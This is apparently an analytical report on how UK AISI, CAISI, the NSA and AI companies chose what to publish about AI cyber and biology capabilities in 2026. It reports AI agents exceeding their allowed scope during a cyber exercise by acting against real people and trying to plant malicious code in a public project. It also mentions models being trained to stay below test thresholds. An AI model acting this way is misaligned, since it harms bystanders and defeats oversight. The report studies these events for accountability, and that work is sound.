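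None of the three reasons explains the last two rows well. If UK AISI had written that it tried six protocols and five worked, an attacker would have gained nothing, because that sentence doesn't describe a procedure. The same is true of the number of novices in a study. A very high success rate might encourage someone to try, hence the "slightly" in the table, but UK AISI had already announced that novices can succeed. Most likely, the work was unfinished or awaiting separate publication, as the promise of further results suggests, which would mean the institute published its conclusion well before the evidence.

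### Chemical and biological posts in 2026

By late November 2026, UK AISI's blog listed only two chemistry and biology posts for the year, both dated 26 October. It didn't list a second Trends Report, though the first was less than a year old.

The two posts are more open about their methods than the Trends Report, and each links to a full research paper. The first, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), introduces a test built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The accompanying paper, *ReproBAIT* (2026), identifies the tools and gives the results for each. The second post, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), examines a safeguard for AI models that work with proteins, in which developers remove hazardous material from the data before training. AISI found that this worked and largely preserved the models'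 other abilities, but that further training might undo it.

That last finding is sensitive because attackers can learn from it that a protection may not hold. UK AISI published it anyway, presumably because developers sometimes cite this kind of filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's weights. If the protection is weaker than they believe, they need to know before the release, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

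Both posts cover specialised biological tools and how to control them. Neither updates the scores of general-purpose models or provides the missing data on novices. The institute seems more willing to publish in detail when it's studying a safeguard than when it's measuring how much a chatbot could help. Its cyber posts from the same year, however, name general-purpose models and report what they could do. UK AISI still shares its chemistry and biology findings directly with companies and governments, their main audience.

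### Access to the models

UK AISI can report only on models that companies share with it. For the Trends Report, companies let the institute send questions to their models, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. The institute often couldn't train the models further, which is one reason it thinks its scores may understate what the models can do.

In September 2026 the institute's access to new models came into doubt. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described as a first for the company. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the US wanted to make sure its own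 systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) pointed out that the dispute affected more than one model, because both companies had just released new ones on 22 September.

The institute can test some models after release, as it did in 2024. That wouldn't have worked for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to certain American organisations.

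The White House reversed its request within weeks, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

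The episode shows that when trends are published without model names, readers can't tell from the chart that a model is missing. If a company withholds its strongest model, the line for the best score so far understates progress. Readers know that Mythos 5.1 was missing in September because journalists reported it and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it.

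## Why cyber capabilities are described in more detail

UK AISI is much more open about hacking than about biology. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute named the model in the title of a post and described how far the model got in taking over a simulated company network. It published no comparable result for biology that year. The International Report also gives more detail about hacking than about biology.

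### The International Report

The 2026 edition has a table of types of cyberattack and the trend in each. It also quotes threat intelligence, meaning security teams' accounts of attackers they have observed. Criminals and governments attack computer networks every day, so security firms have plenty to publish. Biological attacks are rare, and the report had no comparable body of public material on biological attackers. Some of the difference in detail therefore reflects how much public material was available rather than caution.

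The edition also describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in real software. This result is easier to interpret than o3's result on the virology test, because the agent did the work itself instead of answering questions about it. Software companies also search for vulnerabilities to fix, so the result matters to defenders as much as to attackers.

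### UK AISI's cyber tests

UK AISI's Trends Report sorts cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to complete them. By late 2025 the best models completed half of the apprentice tasks, which call for less than a year's experience, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 UK AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert tasks, which typically call for more than ten years' experience. A lay reader can understand "apprentice" much more easily than a biology score of 0.6 above the expert baseline.

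The institute also estimated how long a task models could complete unaided. It measured length by the time a human expert would need, and counted the length at which a model had a 50% chance of success. That length doubled roughly every eight months. If $L_0$ is the length at the start and $t$ is the number of months since then,

$$L(t) = L_0 \times 2^{t/8}.$$

If task length doubled every eight months, models that managed five-minute tasks in early 2023 would be followed 30 months later by models that managed 67-minute tasks. This fits UK AISI's figures of less than ten minutes in early 2023 and more than an hour by mid-2025. UK AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter. The task lengths are experts' estimates, not timings of people at work.

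Another chart covers a *cyber range*, a network of computers built to resemble a real target. The model has to find nine hidden pieces of text, called flags, and each one takes a series of actions. UK AISI published results for the first three. Models were getting better at the easiest, but success rates on the other two remained low. The institute tested each flag separately, so the chart doesn't show whether a model could find all three in a row.

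UK AISI was surprisingly open about how it got better results from a model. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and raised the success rate by nearly ten percentage points. Their best scaffold needed only about 13% as much text processing as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. The caption lists the parts they changed. An attacker could probably learn more from that list than from any of the scores, because it shows where extra effort improved results.

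UK AISI has also released Inspect Cyber, an open-source version of its framework for building and running these tests. Other laboratories can use it to write their own tasks without seeing the institute's.

The Trends Report left the models unnamed, but the institute dropped that practice in its 2026 cyber posts. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" exercises. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps over all ten. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps:

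$$\frac{10 \times 22 - 3 \times 32}{7} \approx 18.$$

Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. When Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than the older model usually did. Readers can work this out because UK AISI gave the number of attempts.

Another of the institute's 2026 posts compares named open-weight and closed models. CAISI, too, published cyber tests of named models before it stopped publishing.

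| UK AISI's public results | Chemistry and biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Names of general-purpose models | Missing from the Trends Report | Missing from the Trends Report, given in 2026 posts |
| Description of the hardest tasks | Letter and scientific field | Difficulty level, number of steps, start and end points |
| Number of attempts or participants | Missing for the novice studies | Given |
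| Help for other testers | Descriptions of methods | Open-source software for building and running tests |
| Test items in the Trends Report | Withheld | Withheld |

### The August 2026 incident report

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AI agents working on a cyber exercise had been acting on the live internet against real people and organisations. On 4 August, AISI published its *Incident Report* along with a technical report, which was 35 pages long according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

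The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. Staff counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

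UK AISI also gave the number of runs for each model, so readers can calculate rates. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how either model usually behaves, because UK AISI had switched off the companies' cyber filters, and the runs weren't independent, since some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

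UK AISI was just as specific about its own mistakes. It had given the agents internet access on purpose and hadn't reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within its intended scope.

UK AISI left out the names of the software project and the people the agents had targeted. In the technical report, it replaced the names of people and accounts with labels and in places summarised the model's reasoning. The shorter report names only two of the seven models. UK AISI didn't explain these omissions, but most of them look like an effort to protect bystanders. The labels keep a volunteer programmer from becoming known as the person an AI tried to trick, without hiding the attack itself. The institute may have summarised the reasoning for commercial reasons,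 since developers often keep a model's raw reasoning private to stop competitors from copying it.

The technical report describes attacks in more detail than any of the institute's biology publications describe laboratory work. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, described a diagram from the report that shows the steps of the agent's main attack in order and includes some of its wording. Security specialists already knew the methods, so the diagram probably taught attackers little.

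UK AISI said it was disclosing the incident so that others could learn from it. Outside readers should be able to criticise the set-up, and Willison did. He was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, and considered the result "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were off as well. The agent's published reasoning was also useful, because it supports UK AISI's statement that it couldn't be sure what the agent believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quoted a passage in which the agent judged that it was probably on the real GitHub, the site that hosts the project, yet the agent appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

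The institute then investigated that question. It examined the agent's reasoning more closely and ran a large evaluation of eight recent models to see how common the behaviour was (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, November 2026).

UK AISI probably couldn't have kept the incident secret anyway, because the agent had acted in public and a GitHub user had publicly warned that its code was malicious. The institute could still choose how much to explain. It explained a lot in writing but declined interview requests from Scientific American, and the government made none of its staff available for comment. Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the companies' new models. The institute planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which could help address that suspicion.

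### Four common explanations

The usual argument for greater openness about cyber capabilities starts with patching. When a software company learns of a flaw, it can often send its customers a fix within days, while a new vaccine against a biological threat usually takes much longer. Publicity about a software flaw can also push slow customers to install the fix.

The chance to patch a flaw is a good reason to publish it, but most of what UK AISI publishes about cyber measures what models can do. A result such as a model completing 22 of 32 steps gives a company nothing to patch. It helps defenders less directly, by showing them how urgently they need to improve their security, and it may also help an attacker choose a model. The developer of a closed model can respond by tightening safeguards or restricting access, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. UK AISI still named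 open-weight models in its comparison, so patching can't be the whole explanation.

A description of a software flaw also becomes mostly of historical interest once nearly everyone has installed the fix, whereas a method for growing a pathogen may work for decades. This justifies giving more detail about old software flaws. It doesn't justify giving more detail about models' scores on cyber tests than on biology tests, because scores in both fields go out of date quickly as better models replace the ones tested.

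Security researchers also have a custom for disclosing flaws. They tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. UK AISI followed a version of this in August, when it told GitHub what had happened and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind before publishing. Biology has no equally routine procedure, and the Frontier Model Forum's tiers for sharing results date only from 2025. The security custom makes publication easier because researchers don't have to decide from scratch each time, but it works best when a single company owns the flawed product and can repair it.

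No treaty bans the development of hacking tools in the way that the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons. Criminal law protects other people's computers, but a tester can lawfully build a network and let a model attack it. Cyber tests can therefore come close to a real attack, while biologists have to use proxy tasks. This helps to explain why there are more and better cyber results, but not why the institutes publish them, since they could keep the results private.

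### The NSA's remedy without a weakness

In December 2026, officials and companies were as guarded about a cyber finding as they usually are about biology. The finding concerned cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cyber offices said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies didn't consider these discoveries an immediate and widespread threat. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) pointed out that the agencies named neither the companies nor the affected methods.

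The NSA was much more specific about the remedy. It told the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It advised them to list the methods they used, deal with equipment that couldn't be updated and adopt a particular version of the standard that secures web connections, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Its guidance also identified several older methods to remove, including some in wide use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The government hadn't approved these methods for its own systems, so listing them doesn't show that they are newly weak.

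Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a fuller account on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They defended the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

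The usual reasons for openness are weak here because no company can patch a mathematical weakness. Everyone who uses an affected method has to replace it, which takes years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for moving important federal systems, depending on their use. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems and expect to finish by mid-2027. DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026) reports that some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole life, and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

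Switching to new encryption also won't fully remove the weakness. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and a new method can't protect copies stolen before the switch.

The disclosure custom didn't determine what to publish or when, either. The finders told the authorities privately, as the custom requires, but no single maker could issue a fix and so begin the countdown to publication. The finders consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and announced no date for releasing the rest. The companies held the methods back even though no treaty required them to.

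### The cost of saying so little

Outsiders had to take the finding on trust. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. His confirmation is useful, but it is weaker evidence than an attack any specialist can reproduce.

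The brief statement also misled some readers. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Otto linked the NSA's warning to that work. Readers who accepted the link had reason to distrust the methods the NSA wanted people to adopt. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the two findings were unrelated and that the new weaknesses didn't affect the post-quantum standards. By then, experts had been urging calm (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*), and a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

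The NSA and the companies were probably right to withhold the method. Operators don't need it to carry out the remedy, and an attacker could exploit it for years. But a sentence saying the new standards weren't implicated could have prevented much of the confusion. The companies published such a sentence three days later, after consulting the government on disclosure, so it presumably wasn't too dangerous to publish on 2 December.

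### Three cryptography findings in five months

Anthropic made different choices about similar research in the second half of 2026. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very common encryption method. Neither attack affected a system in use. Anthropic also published the November attack on the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said this attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical.

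| Finding | Threat to systems in use | What the company published |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK and weakened AES, July | None at the time | The attacks |
| Post-quantum standards, November | Theoretical, far from practical | The attack |
| Some current internet cryptography, December | Real but not immediate, and slow to repair | That the weaknesses exist, and the remedy |

Publication let outsiders examine the July attacks, though one was easier to check than the other. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was a subtler gain in speed and much harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof could help, but only if it proved the right theorem.

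All three findings are about cyber security, so the field can't explain why Anthropic treated the last one differently. The better explanation is how much damage an attacker could do before defenders finished the repair. This also fits a biological example. When the International Report described weaknesses in DNA order screening in January 2025, a software update could already fix most of the problem. The explanation doesn't fit every case, since UK AISI named open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, but it predicts what publishers will print better than the division between biology and cyber does.

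## The United States: from published evaluations to results kept inside government

In 2026, U.S. officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what models can do, and the White House then kept the rules for testing models private too. This was a much broader choice than the one Anthropic and the NSA faced over cryptography, because the government didn't weigh findings one at a time.

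### What the center used to publish

The American institute and UK AISI jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 on biology, cyber operations and software development. The Claude test also covered safeguards. The institutes reported each model's scores beside those of earlier models. The published biology results mostly measured ordinary laboratory research skills, so they contained little information about weapons.

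After its renaming in 2025, CAISI mainly published evaluations of Chinese models.

| Model and date | Fields tested | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, censorship | General science questions only |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics | General science questions only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics | General science questions only |
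| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, security, safeguards | Whether the model answers sensitive questions |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with UK AISI) | Cyber | None |

CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that their censorship might be a risk to users. Its Kimi K2 evaluation described that model as the best yet from a Chinese developer, but still behind the leading American models.

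The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation shows how specific these publications were. CAISI (2026) gave scores on nine benchmarks for DeepSeek and three named American models. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek an estimated 32%. CAISI also combined the results into one rating per model, with a method borrowed from school testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $\delta$, the chance of success is

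$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}.$$

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are higher by a factor of

$$10^{(1260 - 800)/400} \approx 14.$$

On a task where DeepSeek has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The five fields count equally in this rating, so it contains almost nothing an attacker could use.

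The evaluation was useful to other readers because it contradicted the developer. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months, using benchmarks it had chosen before seeing the results. Two of the benchmarks had private questions, which DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on.

None of these publications included a score for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. If CAISI ran such tests, it withheld the results long before anyone told it to stop publishing.

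### The June instruction

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber capabilities, according to a letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The NSA's director decides when to share an assessment with developers and researchers. The order also provides for a voluntary framework for companies to show the government new models before release. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, isn't among the departments that WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, lists as in charge of that review.

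A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's story, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and the instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models for the government's own use.

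The White House didn't confirm or deny any of this on the record. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

CAISI had already had setbacks that spring. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, and in May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why.

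### Two reports after the halt

The halt wasn't complete, because CAISI published two more evaluations in July. Both were of Chinese models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but cites a share valuation from 17 July, so it probably came out after that. The 21-page report separates cyber from biology much as UK AISI does. Its main cyber test is a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, in which a model tries to build a working attack from each flaw. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI described the scoring, software and settings in enough detail for another laboratory to attempt the same test.

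The report describes the biology test in two sentences. The test is private, contains "select sensitive biological queries", and measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than American models did and fewer than other Chinese models. The report doesn't give the number of questions, though it does for the matching cyber test (30).

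*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. The institutes ran Kimi K3 through the same 32-step simulated attack that UK AISI had used for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also reported that its safeguards hadn't prevented it from trying. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights within four days.

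These two reports are hard to reconcile with an instruction to stop all publication. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have allowed exceptions. Results showing Chinese models behind American ones continued to be published, while new reports devoted to American models stopped.

Members of both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, asked on 30 June for CAISI to publish again "to the extent possible", arguing that its reports help American researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, Khanna (2026), asked the Commerce Department why the reports had been blocked. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese censorship, although it was supposed to do so "as appropriate" under the administration's AI plan. That change seems to predate the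 June instruction, since the DeepSeek evaluation of 1 May doesn't cover censorship. A finding that a chatbot repeats party slogans wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so hazardous detail can't explain why CAISI stopped publishing such findings.

### A framework that selected companies have read

The government finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of its contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said that the White House had no plan to release the framework and that only participating companies would see the details. The White House declined to comment on the Axios report. Axios expected the framework to set rules for government access to models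 up to 30 days before release, including rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

The order requires the benchmarking to be kept secret but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the thresholds (the scores that bring a model under review) were classified but the framework was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

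By 10 September the White House still hadn't released it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that sues over what it regards as abuses of executive power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that the defendants were two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments, and that the complaint called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish their search by 15 September and to release all non-exempt records by the end of the month.

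The White House science office had released the first records by mid-September, but nearly all of the 132 pages were blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they showed little except that two senior officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four things. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all the defendants that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the index included in the reply, which gave the grounds for each refusal.

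| Requested | Records in the index | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the framework | A seven-page document dated 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, internal deliberation or privilege |
| Names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models | 28 emails and letters to AI companies, 46 pages | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |
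| The legal authority for the framework | A seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May | Internal deliberation or privilege |
| Terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse | None | None |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The narrowed request suggests that they had agreed only on what to search for and when to reply. If so, the government could keep the agreement and still claim the exemptions. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether those claims were valid.

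The national security claim is puzzling because that exemption protects information the government has properly classified. Constantin had reported in August that the framework wasn't classified, and the White House had gone over it with company staff that month. Perhaps officials classified it later, or parts of it were already classified and the companies saw a different version. A judge could read the seven pages to determine whether the exemption applies.

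### The center moves closer to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing. The story also cited two unnamed former officials, who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Its statement mentioned a new Super Intelligence Force and a study of AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

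The center now keeps the results of its own model evaluations private, but it still helps others test models, as it did with its work on Scale's DualChem benchmark and the draft uplift guide.

### What results could tell an adversary

The administration has never explained its position at length. In writing, it has classified the benchmarking and told Protect Democracy that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons comes from the Journal's unnamed sources. Together, these are still enough to make a serious argument for the administration's position.

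A foreign intelligence service can use capability scores to decide which model is worth stealing. CAISI tested Mythos Preview and other American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The scores therefore show roughly what a thief would get, rather than what ordinary customers get with the safeguards on. Even Budd, who wanted the reports restored, accepted that adversaries might try to steal the technology.

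The NSA can also build better tests than CAISI, because it knows how foreign hackers work and where American networks are weak. If it builds that knowledge into a test, a description of the test reveals some of it, and a result might too. A report that models fail at one stage of an attack and succeed at the next would show other governments where American defenders expect trouble. Publishing exact thresholds is also risky, because a developer that knew them could train a model to stay just below them during testing.

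Timing is another reason to keep results inside government. The government may see a model a month before its release, when nobody else outside the company can test it and the networks it could attack haven't been repaired. Publishing a score then would alert attackers, and defenders might not have time to respond.

This argument is convincing for classified tests and unreleased models, but much less so for the reports CAISI used to publish. Most of those relied on public benchmarks and models that customers could already use. A foreign government can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run those benchmarks itself. The Kimi K3 finding was a strong candidate for withholding, because attackers could learn from it that a capable model with weak safeguards would soon be free to download. The two governments published it anyway, presumably because they judged that warning defenders mattered more. The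 same reasoning supports publishing the other results.

The order's benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI had already published almost nothing on hazardous biology, so the halt mainly removed detail about cyber, where it had been most open. UK AISI was still publishing cyber results for named American models in 2026.

### Three objections

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. No one has produced evidence that it has done so, but outsiders would have no way of noticing, because unpublished results lack the public record that stops officials from quietly revising a published report. Others think the new arrangement might bring the center more influence and money. That could well be true, but it would make the center more useful to the White House without making it more independent.

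A second complaint is that secrecy reduces competition. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories, which have seen the rules, while smaller and open-source developers mostly haven't, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. However, Axios reported that staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open-source AI, attended the August meetings. The rules may matter little to a company whose models are far from the frontier, but it can't be sure of that while the thresholds are secret, and it can't prepare for a review whose terms it hasn't read. The trusted partners also benefit because they can use or study a model before their competitors.

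The third objection is that nobody outside government can judge its decisions. In June, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a government directive led the company to disable it. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that officials feared users could get around safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but few specifics were public. The directive may have been right, but without a published test result, customers couldn't tell whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous or whether other companies' models had the same weakness. The Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars and then publish the data.

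Protect Democracy also worries about favouritism. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, points out that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before, and argues that it is now choosing which products reach the market. The order states that the framework is not a mandatory licence, as Fortune (2026) reported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, wrote on X that the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. These criticisms are in tension, because the framework can decide who may sell what only if companies can't safely ignore it, and in that case it isn't really voluntary. The text would help to show whether companies can safely ignore it.

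### Secret findings and secret rules

The security argument for secrecy applies to findings. A test built from intelligence, an unrepaired weakness or the score of an unreleased model could help an attacker, at least for a while. Publishing the rules would not carry this risk, because knowing how many days the government has for a review, which official makes the decision or how a company can dispute it would not help anyone carry out an attack.

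The government's own index partly reflects this difference. For the record on legal authority, the government claimed only internal deliberation and privilege, not national security. Those are recognised legal grounds, and officials do need room to discuss drafts. But they have nothing to do with hazardous detail, and they don't prevent the White House from telling the public which law it relies on.

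The list of trusted partners is a harder case, because it would show a foreign spy which companies hold an unreleased model, and the least careful of them may be the easiest to steal from. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, so there is a commercial reason to withhold them as well as a security one. It could still publish its criteria for choosing partners without naming any, which would answer much of the complaint about favouritism.

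The framework probably mixes the two kinds of information. If it contains thresholds, or describes how a laboratory must guard a model during testing, the government has good reason to redact those parts. But it told Protect Democracy that it couldn't reasonably separate any passage for release. That is hard to believe, because the document reportedly covers matters such as intellectual property and nondisclosure agreements. UK AISI made this kind of separation in February 2024, when it published its approach to testing without the details of its methods.

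## The case for publishing enough to be checked

Some researchers think a safety report should give qualified outsiders, such as virologists, statisticians or another government's testing team, enough information to judge whether its claims are right. These outsiders wouldn't necessarily repeat the test. Someone who knows how many specialists took a test, how long they had and how often the markers agreed can tell roughly how far to trust the result without seeing any of the questions.

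One reason to publish enough for others to check a result is to catch honest mistakes. A marking scheme may be too generous, or the specialists may have been in a hurry, and the people who ran the test may not notice. Such errors can lead to needless restrictions if they inflate the score, or hide a real danger if they lower it.

Publishing enough to be checked also guards against dishonesty, which is a risk mainly where companies test their own products. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples, Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured evidence about the heart risks of its drug Vioxx. UK AISI and CAISI have less reason to mislead because they don't sell models. But UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill and CAISI answers to politicians. Readers can worry less about these pressures if they can check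 the results.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", came out in August 2025. Seven of its eight authors worked at METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Stanford or the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the eighth was independent. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

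They wrote it for model reports, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. The first version covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology and has 28 criteria in six groups.

To meet the three criteria for *threat relevance*, the developer explains which capability the test measures and the kind of attacker the developer is concerned about, states what a given score would show, and prints a sample question with an answer. In one invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work.

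Under the nine criteria for *test construction, grading and scoring*, readers learn how many questions there were, what form the answers took, and who wrote the marking scheme. Three of the criteria apply if people marked the answers, and three similar ones apply if an AI model did. These six cover who or what did the marking, how it was done, and how closely the markers agreed.

*Model elicitation*, which means getting the best performance out of a model, has three items. The developer identifies the version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools used.

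The three *model performance* criteria cover the scores, their uncertainty and any tests under different conditions. McCaslin and colleagues expect the highest score, as well as the average, to be useful because one dangerous answer could do serious harm.

Under *Baseline performance* (five), the developer describes any people who also took the test, their scores and their working conditions. If no people took it, the developer explains why and offers another comparison.

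For *results interpretation*, the developer reports five things: how the evidence supports its conclusions, what result would have changed them, how it predicts the model's performance might improve, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report earns one point for meeting both, half a point for the minimum alone and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, so a link to another paper earns nothing. The points measure how well a developer describes its test, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the developer described it fully.

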